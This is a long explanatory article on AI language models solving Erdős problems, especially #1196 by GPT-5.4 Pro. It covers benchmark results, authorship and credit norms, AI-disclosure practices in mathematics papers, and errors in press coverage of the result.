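| #1, distinct subset sums (2026) | Studied since 1931 | No | None | Linear algebra | Bloom's version in terms of lattices |

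### Earlier attempts and earlier answers

A problem's age doesn't reliably show how hard people have tried to solve it. The unit distance problem led to many papers and partial results, and #1196 led to far fewer, although Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* calls it one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets.

Problem #728 concerns how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Users of Bloom's website first had to work out what the question was. Tao described the AI's answer as a solution "in the spirit of the problem" as they had reconstructed it.

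The best-known false claim came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. He later withdrew the claim. ChatGPT's searches had been useful, but it had only found existing solutions to the ten problems. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had put #339 into ChatGPT, which found a paper that already contained the answer. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

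Barreto's mistake over #333 two months later was of a different kind, because there the model did produce an argument of its own.

Many AI solutions to Erdős problems are only partly new. Tao knew of no earlier proof of #728, but people had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao's public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems separates solutions with no known precedent from those with related literature. He first listed #281 as having no known precedent, then moved it when it turned out to follow from a 1936 paper by Davenport and Erdős combined with Rogers's theorem. The AI's proof was still quite different from the older one.

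Even the unit distance proof had precursors. In a comment that a reader quotes under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the AI's paper did not properly cite "a history of closely related ideas in the literature". For #1196, the precursors that specialists have named are general tools that had not been applied to this problem.

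### How much people contributed

Price's prompt for #1196 is public and contains no mathematics, so it is unusually easy to judge how autonomous the AI's solution was. The solution to #728 needed some feedback after an initial attempt, so it was only "more or less" autonomous, in Tao's words.

Outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of how its model produced the unit distance proof. OpenAI said that the proof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and that it had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the attempt as a straightforward query to a chatbot.

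Among the solutions on Tao's list by early 2026, those that AI produced alone tended to be short and to follow a standard technique, while the more difficult or original ones involved more work by people. #1196 was an important exception, because the model worked alone and its approach surprised specialists. The unit distances result five weeks later was an even bigger exception.

### New methods and what came of them

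Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid has about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

such pairs, for some constant C, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent falls back towards 1 as n increases. OpenAI's model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin then raised that amount to more than 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

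Opinions differ on how original the construction was. Quanta Magazine stresses that the model used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The MAA emphasizes the model's persistence, saying it worked on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. These two accounts are compatible. Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, saw no fundamentally new geometric tools in the proof, but thought it showed that number theory can contribute more to such questions than people had suspected.

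Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the conjecture for whole numbers remained open at the time.

Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the unit distance proof for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He added, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that", Quanta Magazine reports. He wrote this five weeks after Price's run, so his comparison puts the #1196 proof well below the unit distance proof.

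#119 shows another kind of contribution. Take an endless sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. For each n, choose a place on the circle where the product of the distances to the first n points is as large as possible, and call that product M_n. Erdős asked three things:

- whether the values M_n are unbounded;
- whether M_n exceeds n^c infinitely often, for some fixed c > 0;
- whether M_1 + M_2 + … + M_n exceeds n^(1+c) for every large n, again for some fixed c > 0.

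Gerold Wagner answered the first question in 1980 and József Beck the second in 1991. The last was still open in January 2026. GPT-5.6 later replaced a 44-page argument on the problem with one of about a page. The shorter proof answered no new question, but it is far easier to check, teach and adapt. The first known proof of #1196 both settled the problem and was short.

Problem #1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections of members have the same sum. Sets of powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best previous construction, the largest member was about 0.22 times 2^n.

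GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It built a sequence of ever larger matrices whose determinants shrink to zero, and turned them into sets of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Bloom, while trying to understand the proof, rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and found this more natural. People also rewrote the proof of #1196, which was correct but easier to understand in another form.

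### Why Erdős problems suit language models

According to Quanta Magazine, most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other parts of mathematics. In May 2026, Bloom told Physics World that AI had not, to his knowledge, done anything interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field. Many Erdős problems also have short statements. Problem #1196 involves only divisibility, logarithms and sums, so Price could fit everything the model needed into one message.

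Erdős problems vary greatly in difficulty. A weak model can solve a few neglected ones, and harder ones remain for stronger models to attempt. A list of equally famous problems would have shown no progress for years, because every early model would have failed on all of them.

Bloom's website made this range of problems easy to use. Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that Erdős had written over 1,000 papers and the questions were scattered among them. Once Bloom had collected the questions, Lichtman said, "labs realized that this could effectively be a benchmark." Bloom had also worked out the most sensible version of many ambiguous questions, which keeps a model from solving the wrong version. Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures in Lean later gave AI systems formal versions of many of the problems.

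Bloom also added a comment function to the site in August 2025 after colleagues suggested it, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed within months. Before that, 111 problems had changed from open to solved since the start of 2024, some because people had rediscovered old proofs. Someone with a promising AI answer now had somewhere to post it and a fair chance that a specialist would read it.

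These features explain both why people tried the problems and why models solved them, and the two effects are hard to separate. Nobody has made as many AI attempts on a similar list in, say, category theory. Human competition is also falling. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." If other experts do the same, AI's share of the solutions will rise even without better models.

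Before the unit distance result, Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new solutions, despite the attention of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups. Problem #1196 was the strongest example. AI companies later produced larger results but gave less information about how they had obtained them.

### Tao's criticisms of announced successes

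Tao discussed this lack of information in his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) argues that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. He criticizes the tendency to announce only successes, and complains that companies and users often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

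He added that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be true. The essay is about what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research. It takes no position on how capable the systems will become.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, including three of Erdős's. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company released a 249-page collection of manuscripts and complete Lean proofs of all ten results. Readers could therefore be confident that the theorems were true.

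OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but the software developer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that there was no information on how many other problems had used $2,000 without being solved. Without that number, the model's success rate can't be calculated. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at that price, each solution would have cost up to $20,000.

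#1196 does better than the August results on human help, because anyone can read the prompt, and about as well on prior literature, because specialists found no earlier proof. On the number of attempts it does no better, because published accounts omit how many other problems Price had tried.

One answer to Tao's criticisms is a controlled test such as First Proof, which uses questions whose solutions are unpublished. In the second round, expert referees passed at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten questions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Such a test shows that models can do research-level work, but somebody had already answered each of its questions.

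### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected those he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that other mathematicians would have made a different list.

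Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, because the problems differ so much in importance and in how much effort people had put into them. The selection is his remedy, and it addresses the first of the five questions before anyone knows which problems a model will solve.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It can use Python, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The rules address most of Tao's complaints, since the organisers report every failure along with the budget. They also address Adamczewski and Bloom's own complaint that announcements rarely compare different models on the same problems.

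The results from the first five models were:

| Model | Conjectures solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% |

Astra disproved #74, about colouring graphs, for $218 and proved #126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. It also disproved #1 during the same run, but that cost $405 and so did not count. The organisers overspent by accident because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and they metered it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Most of Astra's failed attempts therefore cost well over $500, which makes the failures more informative.

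Two successes against none on 68 problems would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another. A standard 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that solves none of the 68 could still have a true success rate of several per cent. The repeat attempts are much stronger evidence, because Astra solved #74 and #126 every time, while each of the other four models failed on both.

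At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this is modest for an important open problem. With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, but the total cost rose to over $220,000.

The score probably understates what the models can prove on paper, because they have to write their proofs in Lean and also prove any standard theorem missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unit distances as an extreme case. The written proof takes 18 pages, while the Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depends on a deep result that the library lacked.

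The list is also harder than a representative sample of Erdős's questions. By August 2026, people had been trying AI on the website's problems for months, so the easier ones had already been solved. This is one reason the 3% isn't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's nine solutions from 353 attempted problems in May.

GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved #1196, was not one of the five models tested. But OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the problems on the list, while GPT-5.4 Pro apparently proved #1196 on most attempts. Even allowing for the added difficulty of writing proofs in Lean, this suggests that #1196 was easier for language models than nearly all the problems Bloom selected.

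Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, with solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. He names #90 and two graph theory problems, #146 and #183, as the most notable exceptions and calls their solution a "watershed moment". He does not include #1196 among these exceptions, but he may have counted it in his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of the benchmark's calibre by August 2026. #1196 seems to belong between the obscure problems and the famous ones.

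### #1196 after the autumn of 2026

Epoch AI's benchmark page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the total in about two months. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. These solutions do not count as benchmark scores because the work took place outside the benchmark's fixed rules and budget. Tao's questions about attempts and costs also apply to them.

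OpenAI published that release on 6 October. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery and AI, reports that it contained 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, that some mathematicians call it the "Mathpocalypse", and that it shocked even the most determined sceptics. The *Math* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI records that by early December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a proof checked in Lean.

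By that standard, #1196 is a small result. It concerns a specialised question, its proof uses classical facts, and later models have solved problems that far more people had tried and failed to solve. Finding an approach that specialists had missed was remarkable for a language model in April, but no longer unusual by December.

Expectations of AI were much lower when Price entered his prompt. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the notes for a lecture at the July congress, describes how its author was still preparing slides in early May to persuade working mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research. Four months later, the need for such slides seemed incredible. Problem #1196 was solved just before this change, when a single original proof by a public model was still strong evidence of what AI could do.

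The solution to #1196 is still unusual in how thoroughly people have absorbed it. In the essay, Tao adds a stage after generating, verifying and digesting a proof, in which mathematicians work the result into the standard theory. Within three weeks of Price's run, #1196 had a Lean proof, a readable account and several extensions. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom wrote that Astra's five solutions were certainly correct but that nobody had yet properly digested them.

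Tao expects this gap to widen as mathematics moves from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Eight people produced the first version of the joint paper on #1196 in 18 days. Assuming they all worked every day, giving the same treatment to each of the 372 problems in the October release would take nearly 150 years of one person's time. The true figure would be lower because the eight were not working on the paper full time, but few of those solutions are likely to get eight attentive readers.

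## Who gets credit for the proof

The paper on #1196 has eight authors, including Price. GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced the first proof, is not an author, and neither are several people whose ideas the paper uses.

### Who did what

Much of the work happened in public, so it is possible to say fairly exactly who contributed what.

| Person or group | Contribution | Credit in the paper |
|---|---|---|
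| Liam Price | Chose the problem, prompted the model, had a second chat check the answer, posted the proof | Author |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Produced the bound and the main argument | Abstract and AI disclosure |
| Kevin Barreto | Recognised that the proof mattered, alerted specialists, found a formula for the invariant weight, obtained the Lean proof | Author |
| Jared Duker Lichtman and Terence Tao | Examined the proof, worked out its meaning, extended it | Authors |
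| Boris Alexeev | Produced a Lean proof of #164, the theorem about the primes | Author |
| Yanyang Li, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Quanyu Tang | No individual roles in the disclosure | Authors |
| Will Sawin and George Lowther | Found a formula for the invariant weight (Sawin) and proved that such a weight exists (Lowther) | Footnote |
| Arb Research | Ran the model ten more times | Footnote |
| Przemek Chojecki | Applied similar methods to #858 | Discussion of further results |
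| Math Inc. | Supplied Gauss, which formalised #1196 | Bibliography and disclosure |
| Thomas Bloom | Created and moderates the website | Acknowledgments |

People who did similar work did not always get similar credit. Barreto and Sawin found the same formula independently, but only Barreto is an author. The disclosure doesn't explain how the group of eight came together, so Sawin may have declined authorship. The bibliography is also inconsistent, listing Alexeev as the author of Lean code he generated with Codex but the company Math Inc. as the author of the code Barreto obtained with Gauss.

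### The website, the paper and the headlines

On the problem's page, Bloom writes that #1196 "was solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". He separately credits the eight authors with explaining the proof and its method, and Price is also thanked further down the page. These credits don't mention that Barreto helped alert specialists, who might otherwise not have read the proof so soon.

The paper lists its authors alphabetically, from Alexeev to Tao, as is customary in mathematics. Readers from the many laboratory sciences where the first author did most of the work and the last led the group could misread the order. In the abstract, the authors present the method as their own but add that output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested it.

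Scientific American's headline gave the credit to "an amateur" who had asked AI, while the headlines in The Decoder and heise online gave it to the AI. None of the three names Price or mentions the specialists. Bloom's single line is more accurate than any of them on the narrow question of who first proved #1196.

### Initial and final proofs

The AI disclosure at the end of *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* distinguishes between initial and final proofs. The initial proof is the first argument that the new method gave for a theorem, however rough, and the final proof is the one printed in the paper. For #1196, the initial proof "was generated by an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro". The final proofs were "generated and reviewed by the human authors", who sometimes started from AI text.

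This distinction lets the authors acknowledge that the model found the argument and still accept responsibility for what they published, including any mistakes in the proof.

The disclosure is most informative about the work that people and the model did together. It identifies the downward chain and two lemmas as the people's main contributions to the theorem about the primes, but says only that the model helped with the theorem about the number 2.

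It also omits who started the run behind #1196. A footnote links to the chat, but the disclosure doesn't connect the chat with Price. Elsewhere, the paper credits the people who used the model, describing how Chojecki answered a question "using GPT-5.4" and Arb Research generated proofs with it. Price did much the same as Arb, but in his case the paper credits an "autonomous run".

### Price and the model

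The best argument for treating Price as the author of the first proof is that he was the only person involved in producing it. Anyone with a subscription could have asked the question, but he was the one who did. Astronomers similarly name a comet after the first person to report it, even if that person is an amateur who needed a telescope to see it.

But a comet hunter can usually recognise a comet, whereas Price couldn't tell whether his proof was correct. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the traditional norm that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. As a practical test, Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it, even if the proof is formally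 verified. Price alone would have failed this test, but the eight authors together pass it easily.

Arb's repeat runs also weaken his claim to credit. Eight of the ten produced a claimed proof, so it probably mattered little who prompted the model. "Prompted by" describes his part in the discovery well. His authorship of the paper depends on sharing responsibility for it with people who could check the mathematics.

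The argument for calling the model the discoverer is simpler. The bound, the random chain and the von Mangoldt weights all came from GPT-5.4 Pro, after a prompt that contained no mathematics.

The usual objection comes from the rules on authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gives the standard reasons an AI tool can't be an author in a position statement (COPE, 2023). It can't take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. These are good reasons to keep a model off the author list, but they have no bearing on where an idea came from.

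The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars, goes further and asks mathematicians to assign credit, as well as responsibility, only to humans. Bloom's wording conflicts with this, although he wrote it before the declaration came out on 2 June.

If the recommendation is applied strictly to #1196, no living person is an obvious candidate for the credit, because Price supplied no mathematics and the specialists became involved after the proof existed. The declaration points instead to "the collective human labor behind a result", which here is chiefly the work of earlier mathematicians.

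### The earlier literature

The declaration warns that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they combine. The proof of #1196 is built from such work, so on this view "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro" fails to credit a century of other people's work.

The Substack writer profbachman replies in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians customarily cite only their direct sources. Human authors also absorb far more than they cite. A number theorist who used the divisor identity would not normally look up who proved it first.

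In this case the human authors supplied most of the missing references. They describe part of their framework as a generalisation of Lubell's argument and trace the weights of the Mertens chain to Erdős's 1935 paper. They also used ChatGPT to search for literature, including references for one of the lemmas behind the exact inequality.

The paper describes the zeta process, but its bibliography lists none of the related work that a contributor to the discussion on Bloom's page pointed to. The contributor connected the process with work by Richard Arratia and others, and traced its use of continuous time to a 1968 paper by Athreya and Karlin.

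Nobody outside OpenAI can trace what led the model to the von Mangoldt weights, because its full reasoning is private. Under the declaration, authors should say when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, but the paper's disclosure contains no such statement.

Still, nobody has found the proof itself in earlier work. The older authors are owed citations, and most of them now have them.

### The mathematicians who interpreted the proof

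Tao's essay on AI and mathematics contains the best argument for crediting the people who interpreted the proof. He wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and the other work that makes a proof useful. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it.

By that standard, GPT-5.4 Pro did not finish the job. People found the simpler downward chain, suggested the exact inequality and developed the zeta process. Futurism's *It Adds Up* understated this work by calling it "the finishing touches".

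However, specialists had accepted the model's argument before any of this was finished, so the interpreters can't claim the first proof of #1196, and the disclosure doesn't credit them with it. They can claim credit for the paper, but how much varies by theorem, because another autonomous run produced the initial proof of #1217.

The community around Bloom's website also has a claim to credit. According to the acknowledgments, many of the paper's key ideas first appeared there. An author list is a poor way to credit this kind of work because it divides people into authors and everyone else. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper last updated in September 2026, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom argue that authorship and scientific recognition "must be rethought".

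### The rules in 2026

Under all the main rules, only humans can be authors. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted COPE's statement that AI tools cannot be listed as authors, according to the AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* contains the same ban for medical journals.

arXiv, the preprint server that carries the joint paper, also bars AI authors and requires people to report significant use of generative AI. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. Under this rule Price answers for mathematics that he has said he can't verify, although the same is true of many specialists in large collaborations. According to CERN Courier, arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible, and it now suspends people for a year for submitting unchecked AI output.

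Journals differ mainly in how much detail they require about AI use. Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require an AI declaration with every manuscript. If a model contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Authors who rewrite a model's proof must therefore still disclose it.

The London Mathematical Society's policy, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers any use of AI, from generating ideas to improving the language. It requires authors to cite the work on which the AI's output depends, which is hard when nobody can see how the model reached its answer.

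Practice lags behind these rules. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, examined 152 new preprints from one week in September, in classical analysis and representation theory:

| AI statement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

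The true share that used AI for mathematics is probably higher, because some of the 85 may have used it without reporting it. According to De Bie, Springer says it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for every journal and conference to require detailed AI statements.

The joint paper on #1196 came out four months before De Bie's survey, and its disclosure is better than most of these standards would lead one to expect from a preprint. It has no journal yet, so only arXiv's rules have applied to it so far. Held to the stricter ones, it does well on the mathematics and less well on everything around it:

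| Standard | The joint paper |
|---|---|
| Annals of Mathematics: describe and locate AI contributions | Does so for five theorems and five remarks |
| LMS: name the tools and cite the work behind their output | Names the tools; cites Lubell and Erdős, but not Arratia |
| *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*: disclose tools and computing resources | Names the tools; gives no running times or costs |
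| De Bie: disclose support from AI companies and priority access to models | Has no statement on either |

### The authors' links to OpenAI

Alexeev works for OpenAI, but the paper shows this only in the list of addresses after the bibliography. The disclosure refers to "OpenAI's Codex" but doesn't mention that the person who used it works for the company.

The paper gives Barreto's address as Queens' College, Cambridge, and doesn't mention that he had already said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team. The Decoder reported these plans alongside his praise for his future employer's model, whose use of Markov chains he considered a creative step that mathematicians had overlooked for years.

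For the odd Banks–Martin conjecture, the authors had help from "an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro". The phrase suggests they had access before the public release, and the disclosure doesn't identify who arranged it. It also omits that Price and Barreto had received their ChatGPT subscriptions as gifts from an AI researcher.

These links matter most for claims that outsiders can't easily test, such as how much the model contributed to the theorems about the primes and the number 2. Anyone can read Price's chat, but the disclosure doesn't link to any chats for those two theorems.

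### A disclosure checklist

The paper's disclosure is a good model for other mathematicians who use AI. It suggests these steps:

- Name the model and version behind each theorem, and link to the complete chat.
- Separate the AI's first proof from the version that people wrote and reviewed.
- Where people and a model worked together, identify what the people added, down to the lemma.
- Include smaller uses, such as literature searches, numerical experiments, code for figures, proofreading and suggested remarks.
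- Name the tool that wrote each Lean proof and cite the exact version of the code.
- Credit people outside the author list for specific ideas, with links to the discussions where they shared them.

Its omissions suggest four more:

- Name the person who ran the model, and give the number of attempts, including failures.
- State which authors checked which proofs.
- Declare jobs at AI companies, including future ones, along with free subscriptions and early access to models. Put this beside the AI disclosure, where readers will see it.
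- If nobody can trace where a key idea came from, say so.

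## How the press reported it and where reports went wrong

Most general readers learned of the proof from a single Scientific American article, published on 24 April, or from outlets that retold it. Some errors arose in the retelling, and others arose when reporters took remarks from X and the Erdős Problems website out of context.

### How the story spread

The news first reached people who already followed AI and mathematics. Price posted the proof in the discussion thread on Bloom's website, Lichtman praised it on X, and trade sites picked up the story in mid-April. The Decoder's first report was cautious. Smith's headline, *GPT-5.4 Pro Solves 60-Year-Old Erdős Problem #1196, Finds 'Book Proof'*, repeated Lichtman's compliment without naming him, so it read like an established fact. The page is labeled "AI-Generated", so a language model probably wrote at least part of the report.

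Scientific American added interviews with Price, Lichtman and Tao. Many later reports repeated details from its article, such as the idle Monday afternoon and the single prompt. The article also warned that Erdős problems are an imperfect benchmark because they vary so much in difficulty and significance.

Some retellings were less restrained. Daily Maverick (2026) called the Erdős problems a "holy grail" and a litmus test for mathematical intelligence. Hi-News.ru's Russian article *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) introduced the story under the subheading "The hardest problem in mathematics" (translated).

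Landymore's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*, in Futurism, reused the quotations from Scientific American and added a reminder of Kevin Weil's withdrawn claim of October 2025. The reminder was useful but inaccurate, because it mentioned only one Erdős problem, while Weil had announced solutions to ten.

heise online also borrowed the interviews, but it explained the conjecture with formulas, gave the previous bound and reported the Lean check. From the thread it took Tao's warning about survivor bias, and from X a comment by Bloom, who saw the case as an example of AI supplementing human research. It also quoted Tao's first explanation of where earlier work had gone wrong, which he revised after another contributor objected.

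Price told Scientific American, "I didn't know what the problem was," referring to the afternoon of the run. Heise online's English edition, translated from German, changed this to "I don't even know what this problem is," which suggests that Price still didn't know.

By early May, articles about AI in general were opening with the story. In *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, published in The Spectator Australia on 4 May 2026, Bhattacharya paired it with Math, Inc.'s formal verification of a celebrated proof by Maryna Viazovska. Bhattacharya wrote that Price had succeeded "last week", but the run was three weeks old.

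Two longer articles followed in late May. Castelvecchi added details about how Price and Barreto work and reported Litt's less enthusiastic verdict. Physics World took its praise of the proof from Lichtman's posts but interviewed Bloom, who compared AI in mathematics to automated data collection in particle physics.

Reports also gave conflicting descriptions of the method. According to Smith, the model rejected the standard probabilistic approach, while heise online described a proof built on random processes. The first description follows Lichtman's posts and the second follows Tao's comments, and each is partly right. The proof uses probability, but not the densities that Erdős's argument relied on. Physics World wrongly attributed a probabilistic framing to the problem itself, which is about a sum and doesn't mention probability.

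The BBC broadcast its own interviews with Price and Lichtman in May, and BBC Mundo published a Spanish version in September. A French retelling, Linternaute's *Mathématiques* (2026), followed on 30 September. It does not say when the run took place, so readers could easily have mistaken a result more than five months old for a new one.

Linternaute also wrote that the AI had unearthed a method neglected in the literature, which suggests the method was already in print. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* says instead that earlier literature seems to have overlooked the method.

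### Scientific American's correction

On 28 April, Scientific American added an editor's note saying that it had corrected its description of the Erdős sum and clarified Lichtman's full name. The note doesn't quote the earlier wording, but a digest by Tech and Business probably preserves some of it. According to the digest, Erdős showed that the sum could be at most about 1.6, but he proved only that some upper limit exists. Lichtman established the exact maximum in 2022.

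A second error still appears on the Taiwanese site KOCPC, which reports that Erdős expected the lowest value of the sum to be exactly 1. The conjecture concerns the highest possible sum, which approaches 1 as the numbers in the primitive set get larger. The lowest can be close to zero.

The corrected article describes a maximum score that drops to one. Sites that had copied the earlier version would have had to make the correction themselves.

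### "Vibe maths"

The phrase comes from "vibe coding", which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined in February 2025. A vibe coder tells a language model what a program should do and accepts the code without studying it. If the program fails, the coder pastes the error message into the chat and asks for another version.

Scientific American applied the idea to Price and Barreto, writing that an AI researcher had given them subscriptions to encourage their "vibe mathing". It is unclear from the quotation marks who used the word first. The article's web address contains the words "vibe maths a 60-year-old problem", so the original headline probably used "vibe maths" as a verb, with the amateur as its subject.

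ChatAI (2026) said Price described his approach as "vibe maths", and explained the phrase as intuitive questioning and repeated trials. Scientific American doesn't attribute the phrase to him. The explanation also fits this problem poorly, because the proof came from one run.

There is a good case for the phrase, because vibe coding means getting a result without understanding it, and Price got a proof that he could neither have written nor checked. The comparison also highlights a risk, since a vibe coder can run a program to see whether it works, but someone who can't follow an ordinary written proof has to rely on another person or a formal check.

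The phrase can mislead because "vibe" suggests something approximate, while the theorem is exact and Lean has verified its proof. It also makes the prompting sound more careless than it was. Price and Barreto had learned, from earlier attempts, to hide from the model that a problem was open. Linternaute quotes Price as saying that he had thought up a clever question, though this cleverness had little to do with primitive sets.

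A more serious objection to "vibe maths" is that the phrase, though a fair name for Price's pastime, leaves out what happened after the run, including the work that produced the joint paper. A vibe coder can stop once the program works, but mathematicians wanted to know why the proof worked and what else the method could do.

### Common claims and the record

| Claim | Accurate version | Source |
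|---|---|---|
| An amateur solved the problem. | Price chose the problem and wrote the prompt. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof. | Bloom |
| One prompt sufficed. | One prompt produced the proof. Checking, explaining and extending it took further work by people and AI. | *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* |
| Every expert had failed for 60 years. | Few specialists are known to have worked on it at length. Lichtman made partial progress, lowering the limit to about 1.399. | *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* |
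| No human had thought of the method. | No earlier use of it on this problem is known, but Lubell used random chains in 1966 and the Mertens chain was implicit in older work. | *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* |
| The result concerns "prime sets". | It concerns primitive sets, which need not contain any primes. | Bloom |
| Price is American. | He lives in southwest England, and Linternaute calls him British. | Castelvecchi; Linternaute |
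| The work was done in late 2025. | The run took place on 13 April 2026. | Bloom |

The last claim probably comes from misreading Scientific American, which wrote in April 2026 that Price and Barreto had started the AI-for-Erdős craze "late last year". That phrase refers to their earlier attempts on other problems.

Physics World referred to "prime sets" and to Price's supposed American origin. The term "prime sets" is more misleading, because a reader who looks it up may not find the problem at all. Physics World also wrote that Price entered the problem "without other information". The prompt contained no mathematical hints, but it did include other instructions.

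The hardest claim to test is in Scientific American's subtitle, which refers to "a method no human had thought of". A literature search can only show what people published, and someone could have considered the von Mangoldt weights without following up the idea. The article itself makes the more careful claim that the model seems to have used a totally new method for problems of this kind.

### Public reactions

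The Hacker News thread about the Scientific American article had 436 points after 18 hours. One reader called the proof a unique milestone because professional mathematicians had already worked on the problem. Another enjoyed the summary of the model's reasoning for the rare feeling of "watching the search itself".

Others were unimpressed. One reader dismissed language models as shiny toys. Another argued that combining existing information is labour, not creativity. Several people replied that joining two distinct ideas is what creativity means.

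Readers also disagreed about whether the proof showed that AI models were improving. One wrote that people had already tried all the Erdős problems on earlier models, so the success proved that the models were getting stronger. Others objected that the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, so an older one might have found the proof with more attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro often solved the problem in Arb Research's ten runs, but testing this objection would take a similar number of runs with an older model.

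In another Hacker News discussion, some readers suspected hype and pointed to Lichtman's and Tao's links with Math, Inc. One asked whether the model had merely repeated an existing solution, a reasonable question after the events of October. Another was upset that AI users were ruining Erdős's problems to prove that their models could do maths. This reader wrote that the problems gave people a way into serious number theory, with the hope of a small reward and a little fame. Bloom's page listed no prize for #1196, but an amateur who solves an open problem without AI can still gain some recognition.

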